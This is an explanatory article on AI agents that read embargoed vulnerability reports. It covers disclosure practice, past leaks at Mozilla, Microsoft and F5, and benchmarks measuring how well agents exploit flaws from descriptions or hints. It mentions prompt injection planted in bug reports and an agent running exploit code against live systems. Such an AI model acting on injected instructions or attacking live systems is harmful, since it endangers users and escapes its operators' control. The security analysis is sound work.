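# AI agents with access to embargoed security vulnerability information

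## How vulnerability embargoes work and how AI agents come to read the secrets

A software vulnerability is a fault that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another user's files or running programs on a stranger's server. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Most people who find vulnerabilities report them privately to whoever can fix them and publish at an agreed time, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of CVD and 4% went straight to full publication.

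An embargo is an agreement among those who know of a vulnerability to keep it secret until a set date or event. It covers the time between the private report and publication, and any person, organisation or system that receives the information in that time is a recipient. Until recently, the recipients that mattered were people. Now AI agents (AI models that can use tools, such as those for reading files, running code or sending requests) sort incoming reports, help write fixes and find vulnerabilities themselves. This work gives them information about vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet.

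### From private report to installed fix

An invented example shows how an embargo usually works. Framelet is a free software library that opens image files. Each file states its width, and Framelet uses that number without checking it, so a file with a false width makes it write past the end of the memory it set aside. An attacker who gets a server to open such a file can run code on that server. Several Linux distributions ship Framelet, a phone maker builds it into its phones, and thousands of websites use it to make thumbnails.

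On day 0 a researcher sends the project a private report, which goes into a private tracker, a database that only approved users can read. Somebody then triages the report, which means checking it, removing duplicates and deciding what to fix first. Much of this work produces nothing to publish. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* about the team for PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the web. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026 the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not reproduce or did not describe a vulnerability at all. Daubois writes that impact determines severity, meaning which input an attacker controls, in what kind of application, and what they get out of it. Framelet's fault is serious on all of these measures, so it gets top priority.

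The maintainers write the fix in private. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises projects to set up in advance a private place to develop patches, a contact who can issue CVE IDs and a list of people to tell under embargo. A CVE ID is the public reference number of a vulnerability, and projects often reserve one before they publish any details. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps reporters and vendors deal with each other, assigns the ID shortly before publication. In its process, the vendor or CERT/CC assigns the ID, then a draft advisory goes to the vendor, the reporter and the downstream vendors, and publication follows.

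Downstream vendors build someone else's component into their own products, and the supplier of that component is the upstream vendor. Here Framelet is upstream of the distributions and the phone maker. The downstream vendors need to know about the flaw before the release because the fix reveals it. If Framelet published the fix without warning them, anyone could compare the new version with the old one, notice the added check on the width, and attack any phone whose maker had first heard of the problem that morning. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, an essay by a long-time critic of the system, gives this as the reason embargoes exist.

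Early notice means that more people know about a vulnerability before it is public. The same essay estimates that a couple of dozen people at a single company can see a report, including developers, the security team, two sets of managers, lawyers and executives. Security firms may also be told early so that they can prepare ways to detect attacks. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes how one such firm, Semgrep, used less than a day's warning to add protections to its product and draft notices to customers. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that the chance of failure "grows dramatically" as more parties join, and recommends shorter embargoes for larger groups.

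Some projects also tell the public that a security release is coming, without giving details, so that system administrators can keep the release day free. In 2016 the OpenSSL project, whose code encrypts much internet traffic, gave five days' notice of a release. FIRST approves of such notices if they leave out the type of vulnerability and the changes to the source code. PHP gave about a day's notice in October 2026. The team reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or attacks began, according to a statement quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026).

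On day 30, Framelet and its downstream vendors release together. Real cases can move faster. In *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), the security firm Calif says it reported a vulnerability in the nginx web server on 10 March 2026 and that the fixed version came out on 24 March. An outside observer identified the fix among nginx's public code changes that same day.

Every machine that runs Framelet is as exposed on the evening of day 30 as it was the day before, and attackers can now study the fix. The vulnerability has become a one-day, meaning that it is public or fixed but still present wherever nobody has installed the update. If attackers had used it on day 10, before any fix existed, it would have been a zero-day. FIRST lists several reasons for delay: users fear that an update will break something, need time to test it, or run a version so old that no fix will ever come. Willis (2025),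 writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, describes another delay, which users cannot see. In this "upstream patch gap", a supplier has a fix, but the companies downstream have not yet built it into anything a customer can install. The two PHP vulnerabilities known as PHP2Shell, which the project fixed on 21 October 2026, show the danger of delay. Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) that observers saw the first attempts on 17 October, and that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, when many servers were still running outdated versions.

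### Deadlines, and reasons to publish sooner

CERT/CC regards an embargo as a courtesy from the reporter to the vendor, unless the parties have signed a binding agreement. Most organisations that report many vulnerabilities set a time limit on the embargo. Project Zero (2019) justified this on the grounds that attackers may already know of the vulnerability and that vendors work faster when they have a deadline.

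Project Zero's 90 days became the best-known limit, but limits vary widely. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, allows more than 90 days but grants no extensions. In November 2026, two large finders of vulnerabilities announced shorter limits, Project Zero in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

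| Who reports | Days from report to publication | If attackers are already using it |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 for high or critical severity and 45 for the rest | 7 days |
| CERT/CC | 45 | May publish earlier |
| VulnCheck | 120 | 7 days |

These deadlines determine when details are published, which may not be the day the vulnerability is fixed. Under Project Zero's present rule, details appear on day 90 whether the vendor patches on day 47 or never patches. Until 13 November 2026, a vendor that met the deadline got a further 30 days for the patch to spread. Silvanovich explains in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that Project Zero dropped this extension because attackers with AI models can work back from a patch to the vulnerability almost immediately, so the extra 30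 days hid little from them and gave users a false sense of secrecy. Both organisations also point to rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. People disagree about whether rediscovery justifies much shorter embargoes or none at all.

Some flaws are kept secret for longer than the standard period. Anthropic will agree to separate disclosure dates for flaws in critical infrastructure and for those that require a change to a technical standard. Project Zero has made five exceptions to its deadline in 12 years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

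There is more agreement about when to end an embargo early. If evidence of attacks appears or the information becomes public, CERT/CC considers the embargo "effectively moot" and wants everyone ready to publish whatever advice they have. The reporter is also released from the embargo if the vendor refuses to act or stops responding. CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive when it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and either the agreed date has passed or, if no date was set, six weeks have passed since its last reply. A second, independent report of the same vulnerability does not automatically end the embargo, but CERT/CC advises the vendor to reconsider the date, since the vulnerability is evidently easy to find. A vendor may always ask for earlier publication of a vulnerability in its own product.

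Space Rogue, a defender of full disclosure for decades, accepts most of these grounds and would add cases where the agreement itself has become harmful to users. No one lists a company's wish to publish before its competitors. The two guides differ on what should follow a breach. FIRST suggests that a group might expel a member who leaks, while CERT/CC advises against punishing supposed leakers and notes only that people may choose whom they work with in future.

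### How an agent comes to hold the secret

A security team may give an agent its whole queue of vulnerability reports. PHP's security team uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI system for vulnerability research that is open only to approved defenders. Daubois says it follows a reporter's demonstration through PHP's code to check whether the claimed impact is real, and sorts the queue by identifying reports that share a root cause. To sort the queue, it has to read many unfixed reports, which is more than a developer repairing one fault needs to see. People still make every verdict and write or review every patch, which is a check on what the team does with the model's conclusions but does not reduce how much the model reads. Because strangers write the reports, the agent is also exposed to prompt injection, in which a model treats text placed in the material it reads as an instruction. Researchers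 have tried this by putting instructions for the agent in bug reports.

A maintainer may also give a single report to an AI service. Framelet's developer, short of time, pastes the researcher's message into a public AI service and asks for a patch. No one has decided to add a recipient to the embargo, and the reporter will probably never find out. Stanley (2026) raised this issue in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. Maintainers on Stanley's projects were already using such tools to develop fixes and write advisories, and Stanley asked how public services affect the secrecy of embargoed work. The debate that followed is the main record of embargoed reports reaching AI services this way.

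An agent may also find a vulnerability itself, before any human knows of it. Calif's staff and Claude found the nginx fault together. Results vary. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release, judging it too good at finding security flaws. The model examined curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, among other projects, and found one vulnerability in it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's maintainer called the publicity "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". PHP2Shell is a stronger result. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a PHP developer had seen signs of the underlying memory problem in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause the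 same day. AI companies that search at this scale accumulate unpatched vulnerabilities in other people's software. Anthropic disclosed in November that some of its high- and critical-severity reports were more than 90 days old and still unpublished.

The last route requires no access to embargoed information. Open-source projects do much of their work in public, and an agent can infer a vulnerability from a code change, a discussion or a vague warning. One example is a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml language. According to OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, the flaw was reported privately on 11 August 2026, a fix was proposed publicly on 14 August, and the fix was released on 20 August. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison relays a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor and OCaml maintainer, that probes for this kind of flaw reached Madhavapeddy's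 website about ten minutes after the fix went up for discussion. The probes show that somebody's software was watching, but not that it used an AI model. Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence that AI agents can find a flaw this way, since the agents in the test found this one from a hint.

### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar danger is that information leaves the group. A person forwards a message, an intruder gets into the tracker, or a recipient publishes too soon. Mozilla, Microsoft and F5, the company behind nginx, have all had such leaks without any AI agent involved. People also leaked some information about PHP2Shell early. The PHP Foundation reports that the two CVE IDs began to circulate online the day before the release. An agent adds places where the secret is stored, such as the AI provider's saved conversations, and it may copy a detail into a public comment or code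 change.

An agent can also do damage without leaking the secret, by acting on what it has read. Checking a report often means building the attack and running it, which is routine on a sealed test machine. But an agent with a network connection could run the same code against a live system, by mistake or because the report contained an instruction to do so. Daubois mentions no such incident at PHP. A person who reviews the agent's verdict afterwards would be too late to prevent one, so the protection has to come from limits on the agent's tools.

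Neither of those limits helps when an outsider works out the vulnerability without a leak. This problem is not new. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* describes a 2009 Windows vulnerability that at least six parties found independently, and a case from May 2026 in which public code was enough. Hyunwoo Kim had reported a Linux fault, Dirty Frag, under embargo. A well-known researcher linked, without comment, to the code change that fixed it. Another researcher worked out the fault from that change, wrote an exploit and published on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end, with no privileged knowledge. AI models make such work much easier. In the thread that Stanley had started, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any vulnerability found with a language model as "already publicly known", because the next person to ask a similar question will get a similar answer. Tarreau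 (2026), replying to Bachmeyer, reported increasingly doing so already. Bachmeyer's argument goes further than the evidence supports. Two reports on one day in August show that rediscovery happens, and Anthropic sees its rate rising, but neither fact establishes how likely a particular fault is to be rediscovered.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a vulnerability leaked or was rediscovered. CERT/CC asks vendors who receive a second report to check that it is independent and did not come from the first reporter by another path. Suppose Framelet's developer pastes the report into a public AI service on a Monday, and on Friday a stranger writes in about the same false width. The developer has no good way to find out whether the report leaked or the stranger found the flaw independently. Tighter access would help against a leak, but only getting the fix onto people's machines sooner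 would help against a rediscovery.

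## Leaks with no AI agent involved: Mozilla, Microsoft and F5

Details of embargoed vulnerabilities leaked long before AI agents began to read them. Those leaks matter for any decision about agents, because if an agent doesn't read the vulnerability reports, a person or a partner company usually does.

Investigators can use a log to prove that an intruder opened a report, but it is much harder to prove that a later attack used it. Several well-known claims about stolen vulnerabilities rest only on the order of events.

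### Mozilla's restricted bug reports

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, keeps its bug reports in a database called Bugzilla. Anyone can read most of them, but only privileged users can open the ones about security. On 4 September 2015 Mozilla (2015) announced that someone had stolen restricted reports. According to Mozilla's FAQ on the incident, *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), a privileged user had probably reused a Bugzilla password on another website, where a breach exposed it. The earliest access Mozilla could confirm was in September 2014, but there were some signs that it had begun a year before that.

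Bugzilla's logs recorded which reports the attacker opened and when, so Mozilla could work out how useful they were to the attacker. The attacker read 185 restricted reports, of which 110 had nothing to do with software security, 22 described minor security problems, and 53 described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of the severe vulnerabilities by the time the attacker read about them. The attacker could have used the other ten against an up-to-date browser. Mozilla fixed two of those within a week of the attacker reading the report, five more within 7 to 36 days, and the last three after 131, 157 and 335 days.

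Those three slow fixes make up at least three-quarters of the total time in which the attacker had a usable secret. But the one vulnerability that Mozilla connects with an attack was among the faster fixes, completed on 6 August 2015, less than 36 days after the attacker read the report. Before the fix, someone used the vulnerability to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a news site in Russia. An intruder with lasting access can do harm even when fixes are faster, because new reports keep arriving and a few weeks with a good one may be enough.

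Mozilla said in its announcement that it "believe[s]" the attacker used the stolen information against Firefox users. That wording seems to fit the evidence. The logs prove that the attacker read the report before the fix, and the attack on users is well established. The evidence strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same person carried out the attack or passed the information to whoever did. Mozilla had no sign that anyone exploited the other nine vulnerabilities, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a careful attack on a few people could easily go unnoticed.

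Mozilla also benefited from earlier work. *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud* (bholley, 2016), by a Mozilla engineer, reports that the intruder searched Bugzilla specifically for "confused deputy" flaws, in which an attacker who lacks some privilege tricks a program that has it into acting on the attacker's behalf. Over the year from October 2013, Mozilla had written hundreds of patches to make such mistakes harmless in Firefox, instead of fixing each one separately. bholley argues that any attack code in the stolen reports, and close variations on it, would therefore probably have failed. When Mozilla discovered the breach in August 2015, only two of the severe vulnerabilities that the attacker had read about were still unfixed in the released browser. bholley worked on the project and is proud of it, but the logs support the claim that most of what the intruder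 found was already out of date.

Afterwards Mozilla reset the passwords of all privileged users and required them to use two-factor authentication, which alone would probably have stopped this intruder. Mozilla also cut the number of privileged users, limited what each of them could see, and began to audit their activity more closely. These last three measures apply to AI agents too, because an agent that triages a whole queue is a privileged user, and anyone who takes control of it or steals its login can read whatever it can read.

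### Microsoft's bug database

In 2013, intruders reached a potentially much more valuable collection, Microsoft's internal bug database, which described critical, unfixed vulnerabilities in Windows and other products. The public did not learn of the breach for more than four years. Reuters' *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack* (2017) relies on separate interviews with five former Microsoft employees, who described a break-in by a skilled group that also got into Apple, Facebook and Twitter. The group used a flaw in Java, a widely used programming platform, to infect employees' Mac computers, and moved from there into the companies' networks. According to the former employees, little more than a password protected Microsoft's database.

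Eric Rosenbach, a senior US defence official at the time of the break-in, told Reuters that such information would be a "skeleton key" to hundreds of millions of computers. To find out whether anyone had used the stolen information, Microsoft compared the dates of later break-ins at other organisations with the dates when each vulnerability had entered the database and when Microsoft had patched it. Attackers had used some of the vulnerabilities in the database, but Microsoft concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere and that it had no evidence of the stolen copies being used.

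Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to settle the matter. Microsoft had relied partly on automatic crash reports to see when attacks on a given vulnerability began. But most sophisticated attacks do not cause crashes, and computers with sensitive government information are among the least likely to send such reports. The study would therefore tend to miss attacks by skilled spies. Two current employees told Reuters that the company stood by its assessment.

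The former employees said that this assessment helped Microsoft justify keeping quiet, as did having already released many of the patches. In its only public statement, on 22 February 2013, Microsoft disclosed a small number of infected computers but did not mention the database. It probably fixed the remaining flaws within months. It also separated the database from the corporate network and required two authentications to open it. But customers could not have known in 2013 that they had a special reason to install updates quickly. The number of vulnerabilities the group took is still not public, so the case adds little to Mozilla's figures on what attackers gain from such a theft.

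### F5 and the vulnerability that turned out to be worse

F5 sells BIG-IP, a family of products that direct traffic between the internet and an organisation's servers and control who can log in. On 15 October 2025, the company told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had maintained long-term access to its systems, including its BIG-IP development environment and a platform where engineers share knowledge. The intruder took part of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was working on. According to Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025), the intruder first got in through F5's own BIG-IP software.

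Stolen source code and vulnerability reports are more useful to an attacker together than apart, because the reports describe flaws that F5 already knows about, while the code lets the attacker look for others even after F5 has patched everything in the reports. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) reproduces part of an order that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued on the day of the announcement. In it, CISA warned that the code could give the intruder a "technical advantage" and make it possible to search for zero-days.

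F5 had learned of the intrusion on 9 August, 67 days before it told the public, and at least one attacker had the information during that time. The US Justice Department decided on 12 September that a delay in disclosure was justified. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because customers could not install patches that did not exist, and an announcement would have told other attackers where to look. But if customers had known, they could have taken BIG-IP's management pages off the public internet, as F5 and CISA both urged in October.

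F5's security chief wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), published a week after the announcement, that the company's controls had been "uneven". The October updates fixed the high-severity vulnerabilities in the stolen information, and customers had downloaded the new releases 24,000 times. F5 had seen no attacks that used the stolen vulnerabilities and knew of no undisclosed ones that would let an attacker run code remotely.

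F5 underestimated one of the vulnerabilities it published on 15 October, CVE-2025-53521. It first described the flaw as a way to disrupt a BIG-IP system, with a score of 7.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. In March 2026, F5 raised the score to 9.8 because an attacker could use the flaw to run code without logging in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reported that CISA had confirmed active attacks and given federal agencies until 30 March to respond. The Dutch cybersecurity centre had also seen the flaw in use.

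The Stack (2026) connected these attacks with the theft, noting that they came five months after F5 admitted the breach. Beazley Security (2026), a security firm, went further and wrote that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data". This may be true, but the timing does not show it, because any capable attacker had months after F5 released the patch in October to work back from it to the flaw. If attackers had used the flaw before 15 October, the theft would be the more likely explanation, but as Help Net Security noted, F5 did not say in its advisory when the attacks began.

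The case also shows that an organisation can misjudge how serious an undisclosed flaw is. If F5's stolen notes covered this flaw, they presumably described it as a way to cause an outage, which is how F5 then understood it. The intruder would have learned where the flaw was but would still have had to work out what else it made possible. A low severity rating may only mean that nobody has tried very hard to exploit a flaw, and anyone deciding how closely to guard a report has to allow for that.

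### Early warnings from Microsoft to security companies

Outsiders broke into systems at Mozilla, Microsoft and F5. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) carries a different risk because Microsoft itself shares the information, giving selected security companies early notice of vulnerabilities in its products. Some of the material has included proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works.

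In 2012 Microsoft expelled a member, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. According to Cyber Security News, DPtech had leaked proof-of-concept code for a Windows vulnerability. Qihoo 360, another Chinese company, later lost its membership too, but that alone doesn't show that it leaked anything.

A second leak may have preceded the July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The attackers hit US government agencies, universities and energy companies, among others, and the firm that first detected the campaign counted more than 400 compromised systems. The main evidence for a leak is the order of events. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* gives the dates of the notices, citing Dustin Childs of the security company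 Trend Micro. Microsoft's own analysis, which ProPublica also reported, gives the date of the first attacks.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, demonstrates the flaw at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro |
| 24 June | First notice to MAPP members |
| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice; earliest attacks that Microsoft found |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which turns out to be incomplete |
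| 18 July | Attacks reach the US Department of Energy |
| 20 July | Microsoft releases an emergency update |

The attackers of 7 July cannot have learned of the flaw by studying the patch, which came out a day later. A MAPP member is an obvious suspect. The timing matches the third notice, but attackers would normally need some time to prepare, so if a notice did leak, it was more likely one of the earlier two. But Khoa and the contest's organisers had known about the flaw since May, as had people at Microsoft. An outsider could also have found it independently, perhaps encouraged by the news that somebody had broken into SharePoint at a contest.

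The much larger wave of attacks later in July could have happened without a leak. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that those attacks used a variant of the flaw, which the 8 July patch had only partly addressed. Attackers could have studied that patch and noticed what it missed. Any argument for a leak therefore has to rest on the early attacks, for which the public evidence consists of their timing and who had access.

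Microsoft acted without waiting for proof of a leak. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, dates the decision to 20 August. The title overstates the change. Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). Those companies still get "a more general written description", according to Windows Central, but at the same time as the patches. About a dozen Chinese companies were members.

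The new rule's main strength seems to be that it is based on a recipient's obligations instead of its past behaviour. A company that has to report vulnerabilities to its government may pass on a secret without any employee meaning to betray it, and Microsoft might never find out. Threatening to expel the company does little to prevent this. Microsoft told Windows Central that it continually reviews members and removes those that break their contracts, but such reviews can only catch leaks that leave a trace. Under the new rule, customers of the affected companies will get protections later. The rule also depends on a written description being much less useful to an attacker than working code.

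The 2012 and 2025 cases show that a contract and a vetting process have failed at least once, but they cannot be used to calculate how often trusted companies leak. Microsoft would also have to know about the leaks that nobody noticed, and a government that receives secrets this way has good reason to hide it. Companies have some motives to leak that an agent lacks, such as a legal duty to a government or a wish for publicity, although whoever operates the agent may share them.

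### A blog post about six hours early

Another security company published a blog post about the vulnerability that Semgrep had less than a day to prepare for. The post appeared roughly six hours before the agreed time, leaving the flaw public for those hours without a patch from the vendor. On 17 November 2026, Space Rogue, who works for Semgrep, blamed the early post on the industry's race for headlines and search rankings.

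The complaint names neither the vulnerability nor the company. One candidate is a group of five flaws in the nginx web server. Semgrep's *Five Critical NGINX Vulnerabilities Put Web Servers at Risk* (2026) describes faults in how nginx handles HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages; one of them dates from 2015. The post's picture is dated 18 November. If this is the right match, the vendor was again F5, nginx's developer. This identification is a guess based only on the date and Space Rogue's employer, and the date fits loosely, because Semgrep had prepared its material before the embargo was due to end.

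No company appears to have answered the complaint publicly, which is unsurprising because it accuses nobody by name. Space Rogue was in a position to know when the embargo was due to end, so the claim about timing deserves some weight. The claim about motive is an inference by an employee of a competitor. The other company may have believed the information was already public, or may have misread the agreed time.

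Embargoes also end early for reasons other than a race to publish, and this too exposes customers who are waiting for a patch. Space Rogue recalls that the Spectre and Meltdown embargo ended six days early in 2018, as press reports and speculation made secrecy impractical. A recipient can also reveal a vulnerability by releasing a fix too soon. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation accused the software company Chainguard of doing this in October 2026.

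Space Rogue expects researchers to stop inviting companies that break embargoes. Microsoft imposed the same penalty on DPtech in 2012. The penalty depends on knowing who was responsible, so a complaint that doesn't name the company doesn't help the next researcher decide whom to exclude.

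## How much a description or a hint helps an agent: benchmark tests and the cohttp fix

The intruder at Mozilla read whole reports, and DPtech leaked working demonstration code. An AI agent may be able to work out a vulnerability from much less, such as the name of a component and the type of flaw in it. If so, a maintainer could keep the report secret and still give the vulnerability away by asking a question on a mailing list. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by varying what they tell an agent about a known vulnerability and counting how often it succeeds.

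### Fifteen vulnerabilities in 2024

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that people still cite in arguments about embargoes. The test used 15 vulnerabilities in websites, Python packages and other open-source software, 14 from the public CVE database and one from an academic paper. The agent consisted of 91 lines of code around OpenAI's GPT-4, with a web browser, a terminal, web search and a tool for running code. It exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) when given the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it. Nine other language models exploited none, even with the description.

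A vulnerability counts toward the 87% if any of five attempts to exploit it worked. A single attempt worked 40% of the time. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, so an attacker could easily afford several. The 87% is therefore probably the more useful figure for judging how much a leaked description would help an attacker.

Fifteen vulnerabilities is a small sample. If they were a random selection, a standard 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate would run from about 60% to 98% with the description, and from under 1% to 32% without it. These ranges are far apart and both conditions used the same vulnerabilities, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference, and the description clearly helped this agent with this set.

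But Fang and colleagues left out closed-source software and any vulnerabilities they could not reproduce, in some cases because the CVE description was too vague. The remaining descriptions were therefore unusually good ones to work from. The test also compared only a full description with none. It had no condition in which the agent knew just the type of flaw or the part of the program that contained it, as it might from a rumour.

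In the same experiment, GPT-4 without the description still identified the right vulnerability in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of them. It was failing at two separate steps, finding the flaw and exploiting it, and a better model could improve at either one without any leaked information. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up in which teams of agents, passing messages to one another, exploited vulnerabilities that had no published description.

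### CyberGym and its levels of information

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) varies how much an agent is told about a vulnerability, in several steps from nothing to everything. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one, which confirms that it has hit the intended flaw. A crash is far short of a usable attack, so the success rates are not comparable with those from 2024.

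| Level | What the agent gets | Situation it imitates | Success rate of GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched code | An open-ended search | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a written description | A public CVE entry without a demonstration | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the record of where the program crashed | A complete bug report | Much higher than at level 1 |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | A fix that users have not installed yet | Much higher than at level 1 |

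The level 1 description has a median length of only 24 words but usually gives the approximate location, type and cause of the flaw. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines in one file. Naming the right file therefore rules out more than 99.9% of the files. In one example, the description included the name of a function that reads a certain image format and specified which part of the image had to be too short. The agent searched the code for that name, found a sample image among the project's test files and altered it. Its first attempt failed and its second crashed the program. For Framelet, the invented image library, "something about the width" would be a hint of this kind.

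*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), which uses ten of CyberGym's tasks, treats level 1 as the most realistic because levels 2 and 3 "leak parts of the solution". That is a good reason to avoid levels 2 and 3 when comparing models, but they are more useful for judging embargoes because a private tracker often contains those parts. Someone who steals a report along with its crash record and draft patch has the information given at level 3, but someone who overhears a conversation about the vulnerability may have less than level 1 provides.

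For GPT-4.1, the description raised the success rate by a factor of less than three, compared with thirteen in the 2024 test. The two tests used different tasks, models and definitions of success, so the lower factor does not necessarily mean that agents now depend less on a description. The description helped even less with the 142 vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The agent triggered five of these without the description and eight with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

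Wang and colleagues also let two models search the latest versions of 431 projects with no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 found 22, including four of those seven. This overlap gives some support to Jacob Bachmeyer's argument that whatever one person finds with a language model, the next person will find too. But both models came from OpenAI and ran in the same software framework, which probably made them look in similar places. GPT-4.1 also missed 18 of the 22 vulnerabilities that GPT-5 found, so a weaker model's failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence that a stronger model will miss it.

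### The tests of 2026

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use a flaw to run code without permission, not just cause a crash. Its 898 cases come from ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. The agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch, and has two hours to build an attack. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret value that it could not otherwise reach.

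Even with a description and a triggering input, the agents usually failed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. The researchers had turned off the safety filters and several standard defences that make such attacks harder. When they turned the defences back on, 45 of Mythos Preview's attacks and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked.

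Every agent in the main experiment got the same information, so ExploitGym does not directly measure how much the description helped. The runs that did not count as successes provide some indirect evidence. In 69 of these, Mythos Preview reached the secret value through a flaw other than the one described, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw in nearby code. Less often, it decided the flaw it had been given was unusable and searched the rest of the program for another.

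These agents found flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. But the description may have led them to a weak part of the program, and Wang and colleagues note that the models may already have known about flaws in such old versions. Keeping a hint vague or slightly wrong may still not make it harmless, because an agent that looks in roughly the right place may find a different flaw there.

Two further benchmarks come closer to testing hints and unaided searches. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 cases in which the agent must find a vulnerability, trigger it and write the fix. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), like CyberGym, varies how much information the agent gets. In its website tasks, the agent gets only the site's address at the hardest level, is also told which pages are vulnerable at the next, and is also told the type of each vulnerability at the easiest. The easiest level is a fair model of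 a good rumour, since it gives the location and type of a flaw but doesn't explain how it works.

### What better models do to the value of secrecy

Suppose an attacker who knows about a vulnerability has a probability *p* of exploiting it before users get the fix, and one who does not know has a probability *q*. Secrecy then lowers the risk from that attacker by *p* − *q*. The reduction is small if attackers usually fail even when they know about the vulnerability, or if they usually succeed without being told. In the 2024 sample, the difference was 80 percentage points. For GPT-4.1 on CyberGym, it was about six, mainly because the agent usually failed even with the description.

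Better models are more likely to succeed both with a description and without one, so the value of secrecy can grow before it shrinks. Both probabilities have been rising, though not with every new model. With a description, Mythos Preview succeeded in about ten times as many ExploitGym cases as Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 in about twice as many as GPT-5.4. But the newer Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in only seven, and it often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable. Without a description, GPT-5 found three times as many new vulnerabilities as GPT-4.1. In 2026 the free-software news site LWN relayed a report from the Firefox developers that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. The developers had so far found no category of vulnerability that humans could find but the model could not.

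The relative gap between informed and uninformed agents has probably narrowed a good deal since 2024. An agent that exploits one vulnerability in 15 without help no longer represents what attackers can do. But the evidence that the gap has narrowed is indirect, because it comes from different tasks rather than from one strong model attempting the same tasks with and without a description of the vulnerability. It doesn't show that the gap has closed, and the gap may still be wide for difficult flaws.

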